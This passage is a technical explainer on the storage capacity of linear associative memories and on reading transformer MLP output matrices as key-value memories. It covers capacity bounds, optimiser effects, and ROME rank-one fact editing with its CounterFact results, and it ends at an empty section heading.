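*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves that this condition is sufficient and states that no smaller constant works for the sum. A given competitor beats the correct value with probability about e^(−d²/4n). There are almost n² such comparisons, so the chance of any failure is at most about n² e^(−d²/4n). This bound approaches zero as n grows if d² exceeds 8n log n by a fixed proportion. For d = 1,600, the sum holds about 31,000 pairs.

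Nichani and colleagues had earlier proved a much weaker guarantee, that the sum works if d² is at least a constant times n(log n)⁴. Even if that constant were one, the bound would guarantee only about 1,100 pairs at d = 1,600, fewer than exact recall allows. In their experiments, linear memories trained to at least 99% accuracy needed a d² that grew in proportion to n log n, which suggested that a better bound was possible. They also proved that the sum still works when each entry is coarsely rounded, to a number of bits that grows only as a power of log n.

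Recall from the sum degrades gradually beyond 31,000 pairs. Under the Gaussian approximation, about 2% of keys fail with 60,000 pairs, and more than a third fail with 110,000. Much of the gap between the two capacities therefore comes from requiring every key to succeed.

Least squares would change these figures very little. With 31,000 random keys there are 19 keys per dimension, so the ratio d/(n − d) from the last section is only about 5% higher than d/n, the ratio for the sum. A trained output matrix could therefore be a perfect least-squares memory and still hold far fewer pairs than the best matrix for top-1 retrieval.

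### What the best matrix does differently

The constant 2 from the simple calculation is exactly right for the best matrix. According to the main theorem of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, if d²/(n log n) stays above 2, some matrix retrieves all n values with probability approaching one as n and d grow. If the ratio stays below 2, no matrix does, even one chosen with full knowledge of the keys and values.

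To prove the first half, the researchers divide the coordinates of every vector into a large block and a small reserve block. The large block stores all the pairs as a sum of outer products, which works for most keys whenever the ratio is above 2. For each key whose correct score falls short of a chosen margin, they add an outer product in the reserve block, weighted by the shortfall. Only a vanishing fraction of keys need this, so there is little interference within the reserve block.

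The reserve block is small only when the number of pairs, n, is extremely large. It has d/(log n)^(1/8) coordinates, which comes to 1,177 of the 1,600 when d = 1,600 and n = 110,000. It would shrink to a tenth of the coordinates only when log n reached 100 million. The construction establishes the limit for enormous memories, but it isn't a practical way to build one of this size.

The second half needs an argument that covers every possible matrix. Retrieval means that W satisfies (vᵢ − vⱼ) · W kᵢ > 0 for every pair of different indices i and j. Each inequality means that W has a positive inner product, entry by entry, with the matrix (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ. If some positively weighted sum of these matrices is zero, no W can satisfy all the inequalities, because it would need a positive inner product with the zero matrix. The simplest case is two pairs with the same key k. Their matrices (v₁ − v₂)kᵀ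 and (v₂ − v₁)kᵀ add to zero, and no matrix can rank v₁ above v₂ and v₂ above v₁ for the same key. The proof shows that when the ratio is below 2, random pairs almost always have such a zero sum, even though all their keys are different.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* reaches the same threshold by a different route. All the keys in the original problem compete over one list of values, which ties the inequalities together and makes them hard to analyse. The paper therefore studies a decoupled version, in which every key has its own random list of competitors. The replica method, a calculation from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous, gives n log n/d² = 1/2 for this version, which is the constant 2 turned upside down. A rigorous proof for the decoupled version followed. (Both groups used AI models for their proofs. ChatGPT helped to sharpen the bounds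 for the original problem to the exact constant, and Claude Opus 5.5 generated the first version of the argument for the decoupled one.)

The decoupled analysis also explains how the best matrix outperforms a correlation-matrix memory. If scores are measured in units of the spread of the wrong ones, the correct scores in a correlation-matrix memory vary around d/√n with a standard deviation of one, so some are much higher than they need to be and others are too low. Under the best matrix, nearly all correct scores lie just above √(2 log n), the level of the highest wrong score. Experiments with trained matrices at d = 150 agree with this analysis. Wrong scores followed the same Gaussian curve at every load, while correct scores moved into its right-hand tail. The correct scores became considerably more spread out once the number of pairs passed the capacity.

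A short calculation shows why the best matrix has to even out the correct scores instead of raising them all. Let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared entries of W. For a matrix chosen without regard to the wrong values, their scores have a spread of ‖W‖/d. The sum of all the correct scores is the entry-by-entry inner product of W and M, and for a given ‖W‖ this is largest when W is a multiple of M. The sum of outer products therefore already has the highest possible average, d/√n. When d² = 2n log n, that average equals √(2 log n), exactly the level each score has to reach. No correct score can then be much above the average without pushing another below the line. (A matrix fitted to the data could in principle also push down the wrong scores, which is why the rigorous proof is longer.)

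Training on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can find such a matrix. This loss is convex for a linear memory, so any local minimum is also a global one. If some matrix retrieves every value, scaling it up brings the loss towards zero, whereas any matrix that fails on a key has a loss of at least log 2. Minimising cross-entropy with a weak enough penalty on large weights therefore finds a matrix that retrieves every value, if one exists. Least squares doesn't guarantee this because it also penalises correct scores for being too high.

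The best matrix relies on some of its dimensions more than others. If its rank is limited to half of d, so that the map passes through a layer half as wide, the threshold for n log n/d² falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. At d = 1,600, that is a drop from 110,000 pairs to about 102,000. With a quarter of the full rank, the threshold is 0.31, or about 71,000 pairs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* proves that a matrix can reach these thresholds in the original problem, but the proof that no matrix can exceed them covers only the decoupled version.

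### When the correct value only has to rank near the top

The formula includes a logarithm because the correct output must score higher than the strongest of n competitors. The logarithm may not apply to an MLP in the middle of a transformer, because later layers can still refine what the MLP adds to the running state.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* therefore introduces a weaker test, the Tail-Average Margin. It fixes a fraction r, such as 1%, and requires the correct score to exceed the average of the strongest 1% of wrong scores. A value that passes is certain to rank within the top 1%. The requirement is stricter than that rank alone, but it leads to a convex training problem with a capacity that can be calculated. Let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The average of its top fraction r is

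κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r)) / r

and a matrix can pass for all but a vanishing fraction of keys as long as

n/d² < 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Suppose each correct score starts as a random draw from the same normal distribution as the wrong ones, and training has to raise it to κ if it is lower. The expression in square brackets is the average square of that increase, so the formula limits the sum of the squared increases over all n pairs to d². Setting κ to √(2 log n) makes the expression approximately 2 log n and recovers the limit for top-1 retrieval.

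For r = 1% the formula allows 0.123d² pairs, or about 316,000 at d = 1,600. The same theory predicts that nearly all the correct values will in fact rank within the top 0.4%. A plain sum of outer products with that many pairs would leave about 30% of them outside the top 1%. Simulations with d = 400 and d = 600 agree well with the predicted capacities. The limits for a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix are then as follows:

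| Test of recall | Matrix | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Return any set of values exactly | Least squares | 1,600 |
| Rank the correct value first for every key | Sum of outer products | about 31,000 |
| Rank the correct value first for every key | Best possible | about 110,000 |
| Beat the average of the strongest 1% | Trained for this test | about 316,000 |
| Beat the average of the strongest 15% | Trained for this test | about 754,000 |

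The last two rows are weaker results than they look, because one per cent of 316,000 candidates is still 3,160, and some later part of the network would have to find the right one among them.

### Shared values and unequal frequencies

These limits all assume that each key has its own value. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies top-1 retrieval when many keys share a few values, and finds that a sum of outer products then holds only about d pairs. Having fewer values makes the task harder because the scores depend on less of the matrix. With five possible values, for example, they depend only on the five vectors vⱼᵀW, which contain 5d numbers, and the rest of the matrix has no effect. In the linear-memory model of an MLP, a value encodes many attributes of its subject, so two subjects will rarely have exactly the same value, and the case of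 distinct values is probably more relevant.

Cabannes and colleagues also dropped the requirement that every key succeed, and weighted each error by how often its key occurs. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common key is proportional to i⁻ᵃ (Zipf's law). If the memory stores only the d or so most frequent pairs, all with equal strength, the error rate falls as d^(−(a−1)), the best rate that any choice of weights can achieve in their setting. If it stores every pair in proportion to its frequency, the error rate falls only as d^(−(a−1)/2a). Ignoring constant factors, these rates are about 0.0006 and 0.16 when a = 2 and d = 1,600. Storing every pair with equal strength is even worse when there are many more than d pairs, because interference causes errors on frequent and rare pairs alike.

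### How the optimiser affects what is stored

Gradient descent initially weights pairs by frequency. Starting from a zero matrix, its first step on the cross-entropy loss adds approximately Σ pᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the frequency of pair i. The most frequent pairs create noise of about 1/√d in the scores of all the others, so the matrix can't reliably recall any pair with a frequency well below 1/√d.

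Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, compared gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that has performed well in training large language models. Muon splits the gradient into perpendicular directions and sets their strengths (the singular values) to one. This greatly amplifies the weak directions, which hold most of the information about rare pairs. For random keys and values with Zipf frequencies and a > 1, they proved that one step of gradient descent stores about d^(1/(2a)) pairs and one step of Muon about d^(1+1/(2a)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a = 1.5 and d = 1,600, that is 12 pairs against 19,000. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but simulations with a vocabulary of 100,000 items confirmed the exponents. Muon's first step even matches Newton's method, which uses second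 derivatives of the loss.

The difference shrinks as training goes on. Gradient descent needs about 2a steps to store d pairs, and after that both methods gain pairs at the same rate and approach d² (again ignoring logarithms). This part of the analysis makes the simplifying assumption that a pair disappears from the gradient as soon as the matrix has learned it. Muon's early advantage also requires large batches, because the matrix cannot learn a pair from a batch that doesn't contain it. For a = 1.5, gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at a size of around √d, or 40, while Muon keeps benefiting up to around d², or 2.6 million.

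Real keys may also be spread unevenly over different directions. Newton's method gives the same scores however uneven the keys and values are, because it corrects for their covariance. Muon does not make this correction, and Kim and colleagues found that it fell behind Newton's method as the values became more uneven.

With orthogonal keys, no method can store more than d pairs, but the optimiser affects how fast the pairs are learned. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this setting, the loss on a pair with frequency p is about 1/(pt) after t steps of gradient descent. A pair that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. With Muon, the loss falls exponentially at the same rate for all pairs.

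Imbalance can also arise when all facts are equally frequent. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, trained a simplified attention model on such facts. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient descent took about twice as long to learn what depends on the subject as what depends on the relation, while an idealised form of Muon learned both at about the same speed. They also discuss work by Dragutinović and colleagues in which this evenness made a network less likely to discover structure shared by several tasks. These results concern how soon training approaches the limit of d² = 2n log n and which pairs the matrix holds if training stops early, but none of them raises the limit.

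### From random square matrices to a trained layer

The figure of 110,000 pairs is probably too low for a random 1,600 by 1,600 matrix. The formula is exact only as n grows without bound, and it converges very slowly. The strongest of 110,000 Gaussian competitors, for example, is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, while √(2 log n) gives 4.8. In the experiments of *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, trained matrices accordingly stored more pairs than the formula allows. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proposes a more precise version:

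d² = n (2 log n − 3 log log n)

This is a conjecture, based on a simpler model in which all the scores are independent. It fits simulations at seven dimensions well, with a fitted coefficient of −2.97 against the conjectured −3. For d = 1,600 it gives about 155,000 pairs, 40% more than the simple formula.

The theorems do not cover GPT-2 XL's output matrices, which are not square. The variance n/(d dᵥ) still applies, so the number of entries, 6,400 × 1,600, replaces d². The best matrix would then hold roughly 400,000 pairs, and the sum of outer products about 110,000.

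The assumption of random keys is harder to judge. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* notes that the threshold for the best matrix stays the same if the Gaussian keys spread unevenly, as long as they have some spread in every direction, because the matrix can undo the distortion. But undoing it makes the output more sensitive to errors in the key, as it does under least squares. Near capacity, even the best matrix scores some correct values only slightly above their strongest competitors. All these limits assume that the query is exactly the stored key. A transformer computes its keys afresh from each text, so a usable memory would have to hold noticeably fewer pairs than the limits allow.

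## Read an MLP's output matrix as a memory: choosing keys, values and a key covariance

So far we have started from known keys and values and looked for a matrix. With a trained transformer, we have the matrix but no list of the pairs it stores. To treat an output matrix as a memory, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token, a way to compute keys and values, and a body of text from which to estimate the key covariance C. Most later work starts from the choices Meng and colleagues made for ROME.

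### The layer and the token

In GPT-2 XL, ROME uses the MLP output matrix of layer 18 and takes its keys from the last token of the subject. Both choices are based on causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores clean activations to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the full hidden state at layer 15 of the same token recovered 8.7 points. Attention had its largest effect at the end of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in ten layers around layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

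Another experiment gives stronger evidence than these averages that the MLPs matter. Meng and colleagues restored a running state at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed had a much smaller effect. An early state therefore helps the prediction mainly through later MLPs. Layer 18 is at the centre of the MLP effect and close to the layer where restored states stop depending on later MLPs.

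The best position varies from prompt to prompt. Picking the most effective run of ten MLPs for each prompt raises the average probability to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%, compared with 15.0% at the best common position. Choosing the maximum for each prompt exaggerates this difference, but some of it is real. The decisive token for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric comes early in the name, in "Mitsubishi", as it does with "Windows Media Player", so a key from the last token would be the wrong one.

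The size of the MLP peak also depends on how the researcher damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. Replacing the subject produced a much less visible peak, two to five times lower across different numbers of restored layers. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on real text, though they do not dismiss results obtained with it. Another possible reason is that the Colosseum is also a famous building in a European capital, so replacing the subject leaves less to restore. Some of the 6.6 points may then reflect general information about the kind of subject rather than the particular fact.

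Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several layers together, as in the ROME experiment, gives a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Other models do not all show the same pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. Early MLPs had large effects in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had a larger effect at the subject's last token. The evidence is a little mixed, because putting corrupted attention outputs back into those layers hardly reduced the effect. When the researchers set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, early attention again contributed more than the MLPs. Meng and colleagues had seen a weaker sign of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where attention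 in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2.

Even where tracing finds a peak, it does not identify the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with the success of ROME edits for 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the default for that model, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Even so, edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other tested layer except the last achieved more than 96%.

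A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the old fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the edited layer as the place where these methods write, "not necessarily where a fact is stored". The choice of token is better supported than the choice of layer, which is closer to a convention. Tracing results are consistent with the structural argument for using the last token of the name, which is the first with access to the whole name. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J instead of relying on a single layer.

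### The key and the value

A subject does not produce exactly the same key every time, because attention has already mixed in the words that precede it. ROME therefore places short random texts in front of the subject and averages the keys:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N prefixes generated by the model, and k( ) denotes the hidden activations at the subject's last token. The main text of the ROME paper reports 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix reports 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number seems to matter little. ROME's overall editing score, which combines success, generalisation and specificity, was 89.2 with either 20 or 60 prefixes, compared with 86.1 without prefixes.

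Averaging suits a linear memory. The matrix returns the same vector for the average key as we get by averaging its outputs for the separate keys:

W k* = (1/N) Σⱼ W k(xⱼ + s)

This would not hold if we averaged the MLP's inputs instead, because they still have to pass through the nonlinear function σ. But any set of vectors has an average, so being able to compute k* is no evidence that the subject has a single key. If one subject's keys scatter as widely as the average keys of different subjects, k* may be far from any key the network produces.

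There are two ways to define the value. For a fact the model has learned, the obvious choice is the layer's own output, v = Wk*. This is measured directly, but it includes everything else the layer adds at that token. To write a new fact, ROME instead searches for an output that makes the model predict the new object. Such a vector would serve as a value, but it need not resemble anything training stored in the matrix.

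### The key covariance

The least-squares formula also uses C, the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys. ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL computes on Wikipedia articles. These keys come from every token in the articles, including commas and words such as "the", not only from the names of subjects. The stored pairs in the formula therefore reflect whatever the layer does on ordinary text, and recalling facts is only part of that.

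In practice, researchers divide C by the number of sampled keys. The scale of C cancels in ROME, but it matters in MEMIT, which weighs old pairs against new ones. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues multiplied the average of kkᵀ by 15,000, so the matrix's old contents count as much as 15,000 typical keys, and each new fact counts as one.

MEMIT's estimate of C uses far more text. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that it uses about 44 million keys per layer and takes about 36 hours on a single GPU for all the edited layers of GPT-J. C has an inverse only if the sample contains as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Editing worked less well with this minimum, but twice as many keys gave nearly the same results as the full sample in both models. In Llama-2-7B, the keys in some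 of the smaller samples were so strongly correlated that the matrix MEMIT has to invert had no inverse. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the original number.

An invertible estimate can still be a poor one. For independent Gaussian keys, the eigenvalue range given earlier also shows how far the estimated spread can lie from the true spread in different directions. For the 6,400 entries of GPT-2 XL this gives:

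| Number of sampled keys | Estimated spread as a share of the true spread |
|---|---|
| 12,800 | 9% to 291% |
| 64,000 | 47% to 173% |
| 100,000 | 56% to 157% |
| 44 million | 98% to 102% |

The real errors are probably larger, because keys from the same article are not independent. With 12,800 keys, the inverse of C is more than ten times too large in some directions, but Gupta and colleagues found that edits worked almost as well as before. The usual editing scores are evidently not very sensitive to C, so they can hardly be used to tell whether a matrix is the least-squares memory for one particular C or for a rather different one.

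The choice of text can matter more than its amount. Verma and colleagues estimated C separately for five languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it differed most between English and the more distant languages. They also measured how much of an English edit reaches the same fact in another language. For an English key k₁ and its counterpart k₂, this share is

k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂ / k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁

The numerator is the whitened overlap of the two keys, which is their inner product after each is multiplied by C^(−1/2). This multiplication gives the key set equal spread in every direction. The ratio is 1 for identical keys. For German it peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12, but for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Someone who estimates C from English Wikipedia will learn little about how the same matrix handles Urdu.

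### Any matrix fits the formula

With keys, values and C in hand, we could compute the least-squares memory VK⁺ from the observed keys and outputs and check whether it equals the trained matrix. It always does. Let W be any matrix at all, let the keys in K span the whole key space, and take the layer's own outputs as the values, so that V = WK. Then

V K⁺ = V Kᵀ C⁻¹ = W K Kᵀ C⁻¹

= W C C⁻¹ = W

For example, take the earlier keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and an arbitrary matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]. W maps these keys to the values (1, 3), (2.2, 1) and (2, −1). The sum of the outer products of the values and keys is [[2.32, 3.76], [3.6, −0.2]], and multiplying it by C⁻¹ = [[0.82, −0.24], [−0.24, 0.68]] gives back W.

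The recall error is zero for any number of pairs. The limit of d pairs for exact recall applies to arbitrary values, but here the outputs for d independent keys determine the outputs for all the others. A matrix of random numbers is therefore a perfect least-squares memory of its own input-output pairs, and so was GPT-2 XL's output matrix before training. The formula also predicts held-out pairs exactly, so testing on them does not show that a matrix has stored anything through training. If the keys do not span the space, VK⁺ still agrees with W on the directions they cover, whatever matrix W is.

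Garcia and colleagues prove a theorem with the same algebra behind it. Choose F inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, write φ(x) for the hidden activations that an input produces, and record the MLP's outputs yᵢ = Wφ(xᵢ). Let Σ̂ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, and assume that it has an inverse. Then for every input z, whether or not it is among the chosen ones,

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ [φ(xᵢ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(z)]

The bracketed expression is a whitened overlap between the key of a recorded input and the key of the new one. The MLP's output is a sum of recorded outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to z. This makes the MLP a kernel memory, a linear memory whose keys have first passed through a nonlinear function. It is also Hebbian, because it sums the outer products of values and whitened keys. The theorem holds because Σ̂ = C/F, so the factors of F cancel and the right-hand side becomes VKᵀC⁻¹φ(z), which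 equals Wφ(z).

The theorem holds for every choice of inputs that makes Σ̂ invertible. The same MLP is exactly a memory of 10,000 sentences about buildings, and also of 10,000 sentences about cooking, as long as the keys from each set span the key space. So we can't use the theorem to identify which examples training stored. Garcia and colleagues instead use it to turn the design of fact-storing MLPs into a choice of kernel.

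ROME's derivation also assumes that training reached the least-squares solution. By the same algebra, every matrix W satisfies this assumption if the old values are its own outputs, so the editing formula is valid for any W. The assumption is a substantive claim about training only when the values come from a source other than W's outputs. For instance, a researcher could search for the output that best makes the later layers predict a fact the model already has, and compare it with Wk*.

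### Claims that can fail

The formula by itself is no evidence that an MLP stores facts. The linear-memory model also makes claims about trained networks that experiments could show to be false:

1. Each subject has a stable key. The keys of one subject in different sentences should lie much closer together than the keys of different subjects, even similar ones. This depends on W_fc and the earlier layers, and the output matrix plays no part in it.
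2. The value carries the subject's attributes. The output for "Space Needle" should make "Seattle" more likely once later layers have processed it. The output for another building, or the output of a scrambled matrix for the same key, should not.
3. An inserted pair behaves like a learned one. Any matrix can accept a new pair, so returning the new value is not enough. The model should also use the new fact in paraphrases and in conclusions that depend on it, as it does with facts from training.
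4. Interference follows key overlap. In the output of the edited layer, this is again a matter of algebra. The open question is whether the model's answers about other subjects also change in line with their whitened overlap with the edited one.
5. Capacity matches. A trained MLP should hold roughly as many facts as a linear memory of the same size, and it should make the same kind of errors as it fills up.

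Running the same test on an untrained or scrambled output matrix is a useful control for the last four claims. If the result still appears, it cannot be due to anything that training stored in the matrix.

### Keys and values in a toy model

Nishi and colleagues examined keys and values directly in a small transformer with two layers and a running state of 24 numbers. They trained it on random walks through an artificial knowledge graph, in which 2,048 numbered entities form three rings, each with the entities in a different order. The relations name neighbours. For example, "II_C2" means two steps clockwise in the second ring. Every entity is a single token, so it is clear where a subject ends. Causal tracing on 100 prompts found a larger effect for the first layer's MLP than for the second's, and they chose the first layer's MLP as the memory.

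Nishi and colleagues then plotted its keys and values in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Prompts for different facts with the same answer, entity 15, had similar keys and similar values. Prompts for an unrelated fact, whose answer was entity 2007, formed a separate group. They describe the check as qualitative and conclude that the key-value framework is compatible with their model.

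Projecting vectors onto a plane can shrink the distances between them but never increase them. Groups that are separate in the plot are therefore separate in the full space, but points close together in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions left out. So the plot is good evidence that the unrelated fact has a different key, and weaker evidence that the prompts for entity 15 share a key.

The plot of the values adds little to the plot of the keys. For any matrix W, the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two keys:

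‖Wk − Wk′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖k − k′‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If two keys nearly coincide, their values will too, and a random output matrix would usually produce the same clusters.

It is also odd that the keys group by answer, because in the linear-memory model a key identifies the subject and the output matrix supplies the attributes. If prompts about different subjects share a key because they have the same answer, then attention and W_fc have done at least part of the lookup before the output matrix is applied. Alternatively, the network may represent neighbours in the ring similarly, and entities with the same answer are near neighbours. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the whitened key distances of neighbours that share an answer with those of neighbours that do not, in all dimensions and over many facts.

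## Write a new fact with a rank-one edit and judge the result

If an output matrix is a linear memory, we should be able to replace one of its stored values and leave the others almost unchanged. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this in image-generating networks, and ROME applies the same method to facts in language models. The edit is called rank-one because it adds a single outer product to the matrix.

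### The smallest change that stores a new pair

Let K and V contain the old keys and values, and let k* and v* be the new pair. Bau and colleagues kept the least-squares problem of the 1970s and added the condition that the new matrix Ŵ must recall the new pair exactly:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The condition brings in one Lagrange multiplier for each entry of v*. With these multipliers in a column vector Λ, setting the derivative to zero gives

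ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

The original matrix W satisfies the normal equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this from the line above leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ is the key covariance. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the difference between the new value and what W currently returns for k*. Every row of W moves in the same direction, C⁻¹k*, and the new value affects only how far each row moves.

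Take the two keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, with the least-squares matrix W = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]. Suppose the second key should now recall (−1, 0) instead of (0, 1). Here C⁻¹k* = (0, 1.25) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1, so Λ is simply the difference between the two values, (−1, −1). The edited matrix is

Ŵ = [[1, −2], [0, 0]]

The edited matrix sends the second key to (0.6 − 1.6, 0) = (−1, 0), as required. The first key still maps to (1, 0), because the direction (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to that key.

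The delta rule, which uses k* in place of C⁻¹k*, would also store the new value exactly. But it would change the first recall to (0.4, −0.6) by adding (−1, −1) times 0.6, the overlap of the two keys.

The edit leaves the first key's output unchanged because the two keys are linearly independent. If the memory also holds the third key from before, (0, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.3, 0.4). This points the same way as k*, so multiplying by C⁻¹ does not reduce the edit's effect on the other keys. The first key's output then changes by 60% of the difference between the new and old values, and the third key's by 80%. A trained layer also has more keys than dimensions, so an edit can keep the average change to the other keys' outputs small but cannot eliminate it.

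In the image networks, further nonlinear steps follow the matrix inside the layer, so Bau and colleagues could not use the formula for Λ directly. They fixed the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by gradient descent. One test replaced the domes on generated churches with spires. With the direction taken from a single image, the edit changed 90% of dome pixels and scored 0.04 on a measure of visible change elsewhere in the picture. When they let gradient descent change the layer's weights in any direction, the edit changed only 81% of dome pixels and the score for change elsewhere rose to 0.29. Fixing the direction therefore has a large practical benefit, at least for images.

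### Finding the new value

ROME computes k* by averaging the subject's key over random prefixes. The value is harder to choose because nobody knows in advance which vector of 1,600 numbers represents being in Rome, so ROME searches for one by gradient descent through the later layers.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower is to move to Rome. At layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, ROME replaces the MLP's output at the end of "Tower" with a trial vector z and runs the rest of the network on a prompt about the tower's location. The gradient shows how to change z so that "Rome" becomes more likely. All the weights stay fixed during this search, which minimises

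L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(Rome | xⱼ + prompt) + λD

Here the xⱼ are random prefixes, and D measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a". Including D in the loss helps preserve what the model predicts the Eiffel Tower is. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if L falls to 0.05. If it stops early, the geometric mean of the probability of "Rome" over the prefixes is at least 95%, because D is never negative. The final z becomes v*, and the formula writes it into the matrix. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU.

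### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test such edits. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true object with a false one, for instance by changing the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. Because the new objects are false, the unedited model usually assigns them lower probabilities than the true ones.

The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same test to two rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score is how often the old object still has the higher probability on ten prompts about other subjects for which it is correct, such as other institutions based in Ankara. This test is hard because the other subjects resemble the edited one. The older zsRE dataset checks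 one unrelated fact per edit, and no method changed accuracy on those facts by more than about one percentage point, even methods that did serious damage on CounterFact.

The scores, in per cent, come from 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
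| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, its paraphrase score in GPT-2 XL rose to 97.0, but its neighbourhood score fell to 5.5. Only ROME did well on all three scores in both models.

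Knowledge Neurons changes the output weights of a few neurons that seem to be linked to the fact, and it barely improved on the unedited model. This is fairly weak evidence against the per-neuron reading, because the experiment used a reimplementation with default settings.

The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, a mistake it had also made before the edit. After another edit put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as surrounded by Loch Lomond. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits and were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the one from limited fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact. They also found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

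Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. At earlier or later tokens, the edits generalised poorly, spread to other subjects, or both. They took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts at that token.

However, there is a simpler explanation for why the choice of token matters. At tokens after the subject's name, the key depends on how the prompt words the relation, so an edit made with one wording is unlikely to work with another. At tokens before the last one in the name, subjects that begin with the same word can have the same key, so an edit for one can also affect the others. An edit would therefore work best at the last token of the name even if the matrix had never stored anything about the subject.

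Fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33 instead also produced a model that completed the original prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But when the prompt asked what the tower was, this model's output described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. This supports a special role for the MLP, but the two edits differ in method as well as location, and limited fine-tuning of the MLP also generalised poorly.

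### Stricter tests on newer models

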